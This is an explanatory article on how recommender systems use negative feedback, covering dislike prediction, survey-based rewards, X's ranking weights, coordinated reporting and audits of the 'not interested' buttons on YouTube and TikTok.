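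A filter may also remove far more acceptable products than rejected ones, because rejections are rare. In the 20-product test, each acceptable product had on average a 1.6% chance of being wrongly chosen as the rejected one. If a filter made errors at these rates, and a user would reject one product in 1,000, then for every 1,000 products it would remove on average 0.7 rejected products and 16 acceptable ones. That loss probably wouldn't matter in a shop with hundreds of good candidates, but a user with narrow tastes might lose much of what they came for. Alibaba's researchers left live tests for future work.

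*Shape Your Feed* describes a filter based on what people say they don't want. A user can ask for "less clickbait", or tap a reason that a language model suggests for disliking a post. Another model then gives a negative score to candidates that match a stated dislike, and the system removes those below a threshold. This avoids much of the guesswork about why someone disliked a post, and it works immediately, without retraining. But it depends on users being willing to explain their dislikes.

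### Learning from questionnaires

Surveys provide negative feedback from people who never press dislike. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed more than two million survey answers from a Google platform. People who had finished the same share of an item often gave it very different ratings. Users answered only about 2% of the surveys, so the researchers trained part of the recommender to predict the rating each user would have given each item.

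They then combined the predicted rating with engagement to form the reward for reinforcement learning. One possible formula multiplies the two, so a video watched for 12 minutes with a predicted satisfaction of 0.3 would earn 3.6, while one watched for 10 minutes with 0.9 would earn 9. Engagement alone would have favoured the first. In live tests, satisfying experiences increased and unsatisfying ones decreased. Dislikes and dismissals also fell significantly, although neither was part of the reward. With multiplication, though, an unsatisfying video still earns a small positive reward, so training never directly lowers its chance of being recommended.

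The people who answer surveys may differ from those who don't. *SAQRec*, by Zhang, Shi and colleagues, corrects for this at Kuaishou by dividing each answer's loss by the estimated chance of getting that answer. In the earlier example of 70 skips, people were twice as likely to answer about a video they disliked, so disliked videos made up 43% of the answers instead of 27%. If the chance of an answer were 2% for disliked videos and 1% for the others, weights of 50 and 100 would restore the share to 27%.

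That correction requires knowing both chances. Zhang and colleagues estimate them from the user and the video, but here the chance depends on whether the user disliked the video, which is what the survey is meant to measure. No weight can correct for videos that never get a survey, such as those people skip immediately. Even so, removing the correction made the model's predictions worse. In a seven-day test of the whole system, watch time rose by 0.124% and the ratio of positive to negative feedback by 0.333%.

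Li and colleagues, also at Kuaishou, tried to keep millions of clicks from outweighing a few survey answers. They gave the survey its own small set of parameters and blocked clicks from changing them. Removing these parameters reduced the model's performance more than removing any other component.

Predicted survey answers are still often wrong. When Meta's survey model predicts that a Reels video matches someone's interests, the person agrees 63.2% of the time, up from 48.3% under the old rules. The model also finds 66.1% of the videos that do match, up from 45.4%. Meta uses these predictions in both retrieval and ranking, so a few thousand survey answers a day influence which videos become candidates.

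### What each method can express

Pairwise losses work poorly when the user wants nothing in a session. In the earlier case, someone skipped a football clip and disliked a prank clip, and training on the only available pair raised the football clip's score. If the catalogue also contains the cooking and chess clips, and all four scores start at 0, the not-to-recommend loss lowers the scores of both rejected clips by 0.05 and raises the other two by the same amount. If the catalogue contains only the two rejected clips, their scores don't change, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and one clip's probability can fall only if the other's rises.

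| Method | What a rejection changes | Can it learn from a session of equal rejections? | Can it score every item as unwanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise or contrastive loss | Which of two or more items ranks higher | No | No |
| Not-to-recommend loss | The item's share of the total probability | Yes | No |
| Separate skip prediction | The chance of a skip | Yes | Yes |
| Rejections in the history | Later predictions for this user | Yes, as input | Only if the labels allow it |
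| Filter for predicted dislikes | Whether similar items stay in the list | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted survey ratings | Estimated satisfaction | Yes, if the user answers | Yes |

Pairwise losses have two advantages that the table leaves out. They cancel out a user's general impatience, whereas a separate skip prediction has to use other features to learn that an impatient user skips nearly everything. They also don't require a decision about how bad a skip is. The two approaches can work together, and Li and colleagues use a pairwise loss for both watching behaviour and survey answers.

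### Why counting hits is not enough

Most offline tests hide some of each user's interactions and check whether the model's top recommendations include the hidden items the user liked. Such tests, including the one used to evaluate SiReN, treat a disliked item in the list like any other miss. Training on dislikes can even lower a model's score if it removes many disliked films and one liked film from the list.

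Ivanova and colleagues therefore subtracted the score for disliked items from the score for liked ones. The next table does this with their results on the smaller MovieLens dataset. The starting figure is the percentage of users whose next liked film appeared in the top ten, and the other columns show the result of subtracting the corresponding percentage for disliked films once or twice.

| Model | Liked films only | Minus disliked films | Minus twice the disliked films |
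|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on liked films | 15.9 | 7.3 | −1.3 |
| Whole history, feedback unmarked | 16.8 | −1.6 | −20.0 |
| Two branches | 17.2 | 7.2 | −2.7 |

The liked and disliked percentages come from different users, so the differences between them are only a rough index, but they still change which model ranks best. With no penalty for disliked films, the two-branch model is best, and the unmarked model is ahead of the one trained on liked films. Any substantial penalty puts the unmarked model far behind the one trained on liked films. The two-branch model falls very slightly behind that model when a disliked film cancels out a liked one, and further behind when a disliked film counts double.

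Nobody has established the right penalty. *Loss Aversion in Recommender Systems* argued in 2018 that it should reflect the psychological finding that people feel losses more strongly than similar gains. That would favour a penalty above one, but the right value may also depend on how items are presented, because an unwanted film in a list of ten is easier to ignore than an unwanted video that starts by itself.

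Better scoring can't correct a biased log. In the *CoNRec* data, a user's next rejection was a poor indicator of their main dislikes, because it depends heavily on what the old recommender still shows. A model that predicts the next rejection well may have learned more about the old recommender than about the user.

### When fewer dislikes are not good news

Live tests avoid that problem, but the dislike rate depends on both the share of items that people dislike and the chance that they report it. If people dislike 20% of items and report 2% of those, they press the button on 0.4% of items. A fall of 2.44% in that rate could mean that they now dislike 19.5% of items, or that they dislike as many as before but report only 1.95% of them, perhaps because they have decided the button does nothing.

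The Google test offers some evidence against the second explanation. The number of people who dismissed items fell by 2.05%, although the model did not train on dismissals. The number of viewers fell by only 0.14%, so people leaving can account for only a small part of that drop. Users may still have lost interest in the controls in general, but the model they were assigned responded more strongly to their dislikes, which should have given them less reason to give up on the button.

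A responsive button could also raise the dislike rate. If people notice it works, they may report 3% of the items they dislike instead of 2%. Even if the share of disliked items fell from 20% to 15%, the dislike rate would then rise from 0.4% to 0.45%. A team that watched only this rate would cancel a successful change.

Surveys of randomly chosen users are a useful check because they also reach people who never use the dislike button. When Kuaishou tested including skips in users' histories, dislikes recorded through the button fell by only 0.033%, while dislikes reported in the satisfaction questionnaire fell by 1.552%.

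## How do ranking formulas weigh a predicted dislike?

Predicting a dislike changes nothing until the platform decides how much it should count against a predicted click or like. Platforms usually make that decision in a formula. For each candidate item, a model estimates the chance of every action the user might take, and the system multiplies each chance by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

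Each p is the probability that this user takes one kind of action on this item, and each w is a weight chosen by engineers. Likes and replies get positive weights, and rejections get negative ones. The system then orders the candidates by score, usually after further adjustments.

### X's weights

X is the only large social network that publishes these weights. It released the code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), but didn't include the weights until 13 August. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) reproduces them from the configuration file. A predicted click on a post has a weight of 0.4, a like 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 5. The largest positive weight, 20, is for copying a link to the post.

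Twitter, as X was then called, had also published weights in 2023. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for a report and −74 for negative feedback. *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026) explains that the −74 covered requests to see less, blocks and mutes together. The December figures in the table come from reports on X's later releases.

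| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (combined) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −74 (combined) | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block | −74 (combined) | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |
| "Not interested" relative to a like | 148 times | 86 times | 79 times |

Between August and December, the penalty for "not interested" grew by 29% and the weight of a like grew by 42%, so it now takes a slightly higher chance of "not interested" to cancel the same chance of a like. The penalty became heavier relative to the weight of copying a link, which stayed at 20.

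A predicted block carries a smaller penalty than a predicted "not interested", although blocking someone is the stronger act, so the weights don't rank rejections by seriousness. Foreground Digital reports that, according to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people take it.

### Probabilities, not counts

X's ranking formula multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that a particular viewer will take an action, regardless of how many people have already taken it. Reports have a negative weight 468 times as large as the weight for likes (234 against 0.5), so after the August release many people mistakenly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), X's engineers added an explanation to the code the next day. The average predicted chance of a report is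 more than a thousand times lower than that of a like, so on average predicted reports subtract less than half as much from a score as predicted likes add.

At the December values, a 5% chance of a like adds 0.0354 to the score. A 0.064% chance of a "not interested" press, or about one in 1,570 views, cancels that gain. The next table shows a full example with the August weights and invented probabilities.

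| Predicted action | Probability | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 5% | 0.5 | +0.0250 |
| Reply | 0.5% | 5 | +0.0250 |
| Copying the link | 0.1% | 20 | +0.0200 |
| "Not interested" | 0.1% | −43.2 | −0.0432 |
| Mute | 0.02% | −58.8 | −0.0118 |
| Report | 0.001% | −234 | −0.0023 |
| Total | | | +0.0127 |

If the chance of "not interested" rose from 0.10% to 0.13%, the total would fall below zero. That is a difference of three presses in 10,000 views, so the model has to estimate very small probabilities accurately. A large weight also magnifies any error in those estimates.

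A large weight can also have no effect. If the model predicted a 0.1% chance of "not interested" for every candidate post, each post's score would fall by 0.0432 and the order would stay the same. The penalty affects the ranking only to the extent that the predictions differ between posts.

A post with a negative total can still stay in the ranking. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of the August code, describes how X maps negative totals into a narrow band just above zero, so that these posts rank below all the others but keep their order among themselves. The band probably also prevents errors in later steps, where X lowers some scores by multiplying them by a factor such as 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Without the band, this multiplication would raise a negative score, for example from −0.02 to −0.015.

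### What outsiders still cannot check

X said it had left the weights out of the January release "for security reasons". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called that release "redacted" and said it gave only a pretence of transparency because nobody could use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, pointed out that researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the trained model it needs. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to see the training data, since a model trained on biased data may be biased however carefully engineers design it.

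The August release dealt with only part of this. It included the weights and the code X uses to train its ranking model, Phoenix, along with synthetic data for experiments. But the numbers that Phoenix learned from real users are still private, according to *What's missing* (2026), a list of the release's gaps. Ranking now depends mostly on those numbers. In its notes to a May release, quoted in helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, X said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics".

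Anyone can look up the penalty that X's ranking formula applies to a predicted "not interested", but only X knows which posts get a high prediction, how accurate the predictions are, and how often the penalty changes what people see.

Even complete access to the scores would not show how far a post will spread. In *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2023, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warned that doubling a post's score does not double its reach, because reach depends on how users and the algorithm respond to each other over time. Narayanan still considered the weights the most important part of Twitter's release that year, and saw the heavy weight on negative feedback as good news because it meant people could improve their feeds by spending a little time rejecting what they didn't want.

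Narayanan also approved of the 2023 formula's apparent lack of a reward for the time people spend looking at a post. Such a reward favours posts that people stare at but would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula includes one, weighted at 0.004 for each predicted second. If the model's estimate enters the formula directly, thirty predicted seconds add 0.12, as much as a 24% chance of a like. A 0.28% chance of "not interested" would cancel that.

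### How big does the penalty have to be?

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 viewers click on item A and 20 regret it, while 120 click on item B and 72 regret it. Suppose that 1% of regretful viewers press dislike, that the model predicts both actions perfectly, and that a click has a weight of 1 and a dislike a weight of −D. The scores are then

A: 0.100 − 0.00020D

B: 0.120 − 0.00072D

A comes first only if D is greater than 0.020/0.00052, or about 38. Even a platform that made a dislike count ten times as much as a click would still put B first.

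The required weight depends on how many regretful viewers use the button. The table's last column shows the weight that makes the score equal the earlier measure (glad viewers minus regretful ones, as a share of everyone who saw the item).

| Regretful viewers who press dislike | Dislike weight needed to rank A first | Dislike weight that recovers glad minus regretful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.8 | 20 |
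| 2% | 19 | 100 |
| 1% | 38 | 200 |
| 0.1% | 385 | 2,000 |

At a reporting rate of 1%, each dislike stands for 100 regretful viewers. Each of them also clicked, so the formula has to subtract two points per viewer, one to cancel the click and one for the regret, or 200 points per dislike. With that weight, A scores 0.06 and B scores −0.024, as before. Penalties that look extreme can therefore be reasonable when few people press the button. X's August weight for "not interested" was 108 times its weight for a click. In this simplified ranking, that would put A first if more than about 0.36% of regretful viewers pressed the button.

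All of this assumes that regretful viewers of A and B are equally likely to complain. They may not be if, for example, B is gossip that people regret only the next morning, long after they have scrolled past the button.

| Reporting rate for A | Reporting rate for B | Dislikes of A per 100,000 viewers | Dislikes of B per 100,000 viewers | Dislike weight needed to rank A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
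| 1% | 1% | 20 | 72 | 38 |
| 1% | 0.4% | 20 | 29 | 227 |
| 1% | 0.2% | 20 | 14 | None is enough |

In the last row, A gets more dislikes than B even though far fewer people regret it, so a heavier penalty only increases B's lead. This happens whenever B's reporting rate is below 28% of A's, because B has 3.6 times as many regretful viewers. Adjusting the dislike weight cannot help, so the platform needs a different signal, such as predicted survey answers.

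A platform can also stop rewarding the engagement that misleads it. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook did this for political posts in 2021 by removing all the weight it had given to predicted comments and shares. This approach doesn't require users to press a button, but the platform has to know in advance which kinds of content need it.

### From rewarding anger to predicting dislikes

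Facebook had earlier counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), the company reasoned that choosing a reaction took an extra step and so showed that the post had made a stronger impression. That may well be true, but a strong impression can be a bad one, and Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged that people could use reactions to show dislike. Giving the angry face a positive weight was a mistake because a post then earned more points the more it angered people.

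Facebook later tested a ranking formula that included a predicted dislike. Engineers trained a model to predict what the company called lightweight negative feedback, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Cunningham and colleagues cite the results from internal documents dated 2022, which compare users who had the new ranking with a control group.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Post was "worth your time" | +3.3% |
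| Post helps to understand political issues | +3.9% |
| Post leads to useful political discussions | +4.3% |
| Prevalence of viral inflammatory content | −8% to −10% |

This is some of the best public evidence that penalising predicted dislikes can make a feed better. The first three results are survey answers, so they measure something other than the clicks on the X that the system was trained to avoid. The gains on the political questions suggest that people, on average, found the remaining posts more useful. This is especially valuable evidence because such a penalty could also remove the political posts people learn from, along with those that only annoy them.

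The published summary doesn't give the weight Facebook used, the length of the test or the effect on time spent. The survey also covers only posts that people saw, so it misses valuable posts that the penalty kept them from seeing.

The same documents describe a second use of negative reactions, in which Facebook added up the reactions to everything an account or page had posted and looked for accounts and pages that drew negative reactions from many different kinds of people. This identified low-quality content well enough to shift answers to the question "is this high quality" by more than 2%. Requiring negative reactions from a variety of people also makes it harder for one hostile group to get an account treated as low quality.

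A rejection can also affect ranking through a direct rule, which works even if the model has learned nothing from the rejection. On Facebook, clicking "Show less" on a post temporarily lowers its score and the scores of similar posts for that user, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* describes a similar rule in Twitter's 2023 code. Clicking "not interested" reduced the author's score for that user for 140 days, in addition to the penalty for a predicted dislike.

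### Coordinated reports

When a dislike can sharply lower a post's ranking, people have a reason to dislike posts just to hide them from others. Cunningham and colleagues write that people often use controls strategically to influence what other users are shown. They cite a 2019 study of Twitter in which people reported or dismissed posts to help themselves, their accounts or a cause.

Suppose 1,000 ordinary users see a post and two of them press "not interested", a rate of 0.2%. Fifty members of a hostile group then view it and all press the button, which raises the rate to about 5%. If the model predicted a 5% chance of a press for every user, X's December weight would subtract 2.79 from the post's score, while a like predicted with 100% probability would add 0.708.

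X's system is less exposed than this suggests, because its model makes a separate prediction for each viewer. According to Antipov, X's engineers write in the code that a reaction mainly affects recommendations to people who behave like the person who reacted. Reactions also count only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post from there should have little effect on ranking.

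Social Media Today reported that the penalties apply only to the viewer concerned and don't affect a post's wider reach. That is true of the calculation, which scores a post separately for each viewer, but the model learns to make its predictions from other people's reactions. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* notes that coordinated reports could still influence training, moderation or other systems outside the formula.

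Platforms at the workshop described three defences:

- A cap limits how much one user's rejections can count. It stops a single person from rejecting hundreds of posts to great effect, but does little against fifty people who each press once.
- Normalising adjusts for how often each user presses the button, so that a rejection from someone who rejects nearly everything counts for less.
- A trust score estimates how reliable a user's reports are. The platform can use it to decide whether to demote a post at once or send it to a human reviewer, and to find accounts that act together.

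Suppose the platform in the example gives the fifty hostile accounts a trust score of 0.05, so that each counts as a twentieth of a person. The rate then falls from 5% to 0.45%, which is still more than double the honest rate. This works only if the platform identifies the hostile accounts correctly. People who face a lot of harassment also file a lot of reports, and if reviewers wrongly reject some of them, a trust score could make the system ignore the users who most need it.

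### Posts people dislike and still value

Acting on even sincere dislikes can hide things worth seeing. People may press "not interested" on a report about a war because it upsets them, or on a correction because it shows they were wrong. When Facebook's staff debated how to treat anger, one employee argued that posts that generate it might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, an account of leaked company documents.

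Personal predictions reduce this problem but don't remove it. A post that criticises a politician keeps its score for people likely to welcome it but loses points for the politician's supporters. Each group may be more satisfied, but it sees less of the other's arguments. This happened when Milli, Carroll and colleagues ranked tweets by users' own answers.

The penalty may also change what people post. Foreground Digital tells its readers that avoiding mutes and reports matters more than chasing any positive signal. Everyone gains if writers respond by posting less spam, but they can also avoid rejection by never saying anything controversial. In *Does the new X Algorithm Discourage Debate in the Public Square?*, imkingginger, a user who takes part in theological arguments, complains that a penalty learned from blocks, mutes and reports makes social media worthless for debate. This is one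 person's opinion, and nobody has published a measurement of how much debate X's penalties suppress.

A platform could protect some of this content by asking a different survey question. Workshop participants often got significantly different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A formula that included predictions for both could keep an unpleasant but important post near the top. Someone would still have to decide how much importance should count against displeasure, because the data don't determine this.

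### When the complaints stop but the regret does not

A dislike is a proxy for dissatisfaction, just as a click is a proxy for satisfaction, and ranking by dislikes has a similar side effect. Suppose two versions of item B both have 120 clicks and 72 regretful viewers per 1,000. For the first version, 1% of regretful viewers press dislike, and for the second, 0.2% do. In the table, a dislike has 108 times the weight of a click, the ratio in X's August formula.

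| Item | Regretful viewers per 1,000 | Dislikes per 100,000 viewers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, viewers rarely complain | 72 | 14 | 0.104 |
| A | 20 | 20 | 0.078 |
| B, viewers complain more | 72 | 72 | 0.042 |

The penalty moves the version of B that gets more dislikes to the bottom and leaves the other at the top. If the platform then showed the top version to everyone who would have seen the bottom one, dislikes would fall by 80%, but just as many people would regret what they had watched.

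## Do recommenders respond when users say no?

Someone who presses "not interested" can see what the feed shows next, but not the penalty the button applies. Outside researchers can test the button with an audit, in which they send a platform known signals and compare its recommendations with those it gives to accounts that didn't send them. Audits of YouTube have found that "not interested" cuts unwanted recommendations by anywhere from 11% to 88%. Much of that range probably comes from differences in how the button was used.

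### A placebo button on YouTube

The largest audit, described in *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a report for Mozilla, ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and studied 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. For most of them, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's videos. Each person's button was randomly assigned one function. It sent YouTube either a dislike, "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the person's history. For a control group, the button did nothing.

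The placebo matters because feeds change over time whether or not the buttons work. *Meager and inadequate*, the chapter on the experiment in Mozilla's report, notes that videos similar to a rejected one became rarer over time. A before-and-after comparison would have attributed that decline to the buttons.

Research assistants judged about 44,000 pairs of videos, each with a rejected video and one that YouTube recommended later. A pair counted as a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. The table shows the share of bad pairs, from Tubefilter (2022), and the share of bad recommendations each control prevented, from Mozilla.

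| What the button sent | Bad recommendations among judged pairs | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (placebo) | 39% | |
| "Not interested" | 35% | 11% |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Remove from history | 28% | 29% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 22% | 43% |

The shares in the middle column are high because the assistants mostly judged pairs that a model had selected. Across all pairs, Mozilla estimated the placebo group's rate at only 2.3%, or 23 in every 1,000. If the buttons worked equally well on all pairs, "not interested" would cut that to about 20 and "don't recommend channel" to about 13.

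Some users still got recommendations from channels they had blocked. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group and 0.1% in the group whose button blocked the channel. Some users who blocked a channel may have returned to it through a search, but Mozilla doubted that this explained every case.

YouTube objected to Mozilla's approach. Its spokesperson Elena Hernandez told reporters that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because filtering them out could create echo chambers, according to the Deccan Herald. YouTube also objected that Mozilla's definition of "similar" did not account for how the controls work, since "not interested" removes one video and "don't recommend channel" removes one channel, according to Mezha.Media. YouTube added that users in its own surveys were generally satisfied with their recommendations.

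The objection has some force. Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which sets out the methods, concedes that one rejection perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic, and that what people watched afterwards may have justified recommending some of the similar videos. One example of a bad recommendation pairs two Fox News clips with the same presenter, one about Justin Trudeau and one about transgender people. A viewer could easily reject one and want the other. But if "not interested" removes only one video, most people who press it probably expect more than that.

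### Forty rejections in a row

A smaller audit in August 2022 gave YouTube a much clearer signal that a topic was unwanted. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024) used sock puppets, which are accounts run by a program that imitates a person. Each account watched 40 videos on one political or religious topic, playing each video for up to half an hour. It then repeated a single action 40 times to try to get rid of the topic. For the three actions that apply to a recommended video, the account refreshed the homepage each time and acted only if a video on the topic appeared there.

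The table shows the percentage of homepage recommendations on the topic before and after the 40 rounds. The last column is the average relative change across the four topics.

| Repeated action | Alt-right | Antitheism | Political left | Political right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refresh the homepage only | 20 → 22 | 32 → 38 | 20 → 34 | 32 → 42 | +32% |
| "Not interested" | 18 → 0 | 42 → 2 | 28 → 10 | 26 → 2 | −88% |
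| Delete a watched video from history | 20 → 0 | 32 → 24 | 30 → 0 | 24 → 4 | −77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 28 → 10 | 44 → 22 | 30 → 16 | 36 → 24 | −49% |
| Dislike a watched video | 20 → 4 | 30 → 10 | 24 → 28 | 32 → 16 | −45% |
| Watch neutral news | 12 → 8 | 34 → 22 | 32 → 18 | 26 → 16 | −38% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 20 → 8 | 42 → 14 | 32 → 24 | 26 → 34 | −30% |

Each percentage is based on 50 recommendations, ten to each of five accounts, so 2% is one video and small differences between rows mean little. But the "not interested" result is too large and too consistent to be noise. The deletion result is less impressive than it looks, because deleting 40 videos from a history of about 40 leaves YouTube with almost no history to base recommendations on.

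"Not interested" also reduced recommendations from channels on the same topic that the accounts had never rejected. After 40 rounds, these channels supplied 0% to 10% of the homepage, depending on the topic. Accounts that used "don't recommend channel" almost never saw a blocked channel again, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16% to 24% of their homepages. So on YouTube in 2022, repeated use of "not interested" came close to filtering out a topic.

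None of the actions significantly affected the recommendations beside a video while it was playing. Liu and colleagues always collected these recommendations beside a video on the unwanted topic, and they suggest that the current video influences the list more than any of the user's earlier actions.

### How 11% and 88% can both be right

The two audits tested the same button under different conditions. Mozilla's volunteers used it as they liked, on any subject. Only 6,147 of them rejected any videos, about five each over several months. The automated accounts could reject 40 videos in a row on one topic, with no other activity between rejections.

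Repeated presses could have a much larger effect than a single press. If each press removed 11% of the remaining videos on a topic, one press would leave 89% of them, two would leave 79%, and 18 would leave 12%, a cut of 88%. Real recommenders probably don't respond so evenly, but they could still respond weakly to one press and strongly to many.

Other differences between the studies widen the gap in their results. A real user may have years of viewing history and may keep watching similar videos after rejecting one. Forty rejections carry much more weight in an account with only 40 videos in its history. Mozilla also combined homepage recommendations with those shown beside a video, where it found the controls less effective. It counted any similar video recommended in the following months, while Liu and colleagues checked the homepage straight after the last round.

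Repetition doesn't fully explain why the controls ranked differently in the two tests. "Don't recommend channel" worked best in Mozilla's test but only moderately well for the automated accounts. This may be partly because many of the videos most similar to a rejected one come from the same channel, so blocking that channel removes them all at once, while a political topic is spread over dozens of channels. That can't be the whole explanation, because the channel control also did best when Mozilla counted only videos from other channels.

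Mozilla's estimate is the better guide to what one button press will do for an ordinary user, while the 88% figure is closer to what a determined user can achieve.

### Controls that people don't know about

Few users are likely to be that determined, and many don't know which button to press. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube, kept the 274 who passed the attention checks, and weighted their answers by age and gender. They asked whether people had used a control only if they knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations. Those who had used it rated how well it worked from 1 to 5. The last two columns compare these ratings with the audits.

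| Control | Know it exists | Have used it | Average rating | Prevented in Mozilla's test | Cut after 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% | 2.5 | 12% | 45% |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% | 3.4 | 11% | 88% |
| Delete from history | 51% | 54% | 3.8 | 29% | 77% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% | 4.1 | 43% | 49% |

About 44% of users did not know that "not interested" existed. Users gave the best-known control the lowest rating and the least-known control the highest. Their ratings follow the order in Mozilla's test more closely than the order after 40 rounds, which makes sense if most users press a button once or twice and then judge the result.

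Making a control easier to reach seems to increase its use. YouTube's controls took at least two clicks from a recommendation, while Mozilla's button took one. People who saw Mozilla's button gave feedback 80 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for those who didn't. That difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few very active people made the data too noisy. Among participants who gave feedback no more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

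### Cloned accounts on TikTok

An audit would ideally compare an account that gives negative feedback with an identical account that doesn't. Google's researchers could do this inside the company by giving their model two histories that differed only in a dislike. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a way to make the comparison from outside TikTok by cloning accounts.

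The TikTok app sends the company's servers messages recording which videos an account has watched or skipped. The researchers recorded these messages from one account, rewrote them to look as if they came from a new account, and resent them. This gave the new account the same viewing history, although it had never played a video. To check that this worked, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos, then requested the next 200 videos for each account without reporting any viewing. The clones and the original got similar amounts of cooking, and all of them got far more than three new accounts that were not clones.

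Kaplan and colleagues then made six clones of an account with a history of watching cooking videos. Two kept watching cooking videos, two skipped everything, and two marked the cooking videos "not interested". Each account went through 200 videos.

| Response to cooking videos | Cooking videos in the feed |
|---|---|
| Keep watching | 30.5% |
| Skip | 16% |
| Mark "not interested" | 4.75% |

Skipping roughly halved the share of cooking videos, and "not interested" cut it by 84%, to a level not significantly different from a new account's. This took few presses, since at 4.75% each account saw only nine or ten cooking videos out of 200. A language model identified the cooking videos from their descriptions and hashtags. It missed about a fifth of them in a check against human judges, so the true percentages were probably somewhat higher.

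In the main experiment, the accounts that used the button watched each video on the topic before marking it "not interested". These signals conflict, and TikTok appears to have given the rejection more weight than the viewing.

The researchers ran that experiment five times for each of three topics. "Not interested" reduced the topic significantly more than skipping did in three of the five runs for cooking, three for fitness and four for sports betting. In the other runs the two worked about equally well. But the button is hard to find, because users have to open the "Share" menu or hold a finger on the video.

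Unlike real users, these accounts had only one interest, never developed another and rejected every video they recognised as being on that topic. Kaplan and colleagues point out that a control can have a statistically significant effect and still fall short of what users expect, so their results don't contradict people who say the button didn't work for them.

### Going back to the topic

After 200 videos of rejection, half of the accounts started watching videos on the topic again, while the others kept rejecting them. Kaplan and colleagues called it a relapse if an account that had resumed watching then got significantly more videos on the topic than its counterpart that kept rejecting them.

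| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The topic returned after these accounts had gone back to watching it in full, so the experiment shows that new viewing can outweigh an earlier rejection. It doesn't show that a rejection wears off if the user leaves the topic alone, although the paper's abstract suggests this by describing the accounts as having ceased to show disinterest.

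Relapses were less common after "not interested", but this may partly reflect a lack of opportunity. An account can resume watching a topic only if the feed still includes videos on it, and the accounts that had used the button were shown very few. The same may be true of sports betting, which made up only 1.5% of the videos shown to an account with no known interests. The test for a relapse was also strict enough that, with 200 videos per account, a rise from 10 videos on the topic to 22 would not have counted.

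### Telling the feed in words

All of these controls record that a user rejected something but not why, and platforms have started to ask. *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Meta introduced Your Algorithm for Instagram's Reels in December 2025, extended it to the rest of Instagram's recommendations in June 2026 and brought it to Facebook in October. The feature shows users the topics that the system has inferred they like and lets them add or remove some.

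On Facebook, users can also type what they want to see into a chatbot. After they press "not interested", Facebook may ask what they disliked about the post (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Someone who rejected a cooking clip because the presenter shouted could then say so and still see recipes.

How much these instructions count is less clear. On its help page about user control, Meta says only that its systems "take into account" a press of "not interested". Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, notes in the essay *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, although Meta says that recommendations can change within the same session. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.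 TikTok offers topic controls and keyword filters, but states that its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

The audits of YouTube and TikTok did not test any of these language-based controls. An immediate change in the feed after a typed request is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of what the feed will look like a month later.

### When an instruction and later behaviour conflict

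If someone tells an app to stop showing cooking videos but then watches the next few that appear, the app has to weigh the request against the viewing.

When a user tells an app to stop recommending cooking videos, the app may treat the instruction as one more signal. The outcome then depends on arithmetic that the user can't see. Suppose the instruction subtracts 10 points from cooking and each cooking video watched adds 1, so watching ten cancels the instruction. If the penalty also halves every month, it falls to 1.25 points after three months, and watching two videos is enough. If the app treats the instruction as a filter instead, no amount of watching brings cooking back.

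It can be reasonable to let users' behaviour override their stated preferences, because people change their minds and forget old settings. Someone who blocks cooking content during a diet may be glad to see it again later. Filters also make mistakes, so a user who excludes sports betting might miss a news report about gambling addiction without ever knowing.

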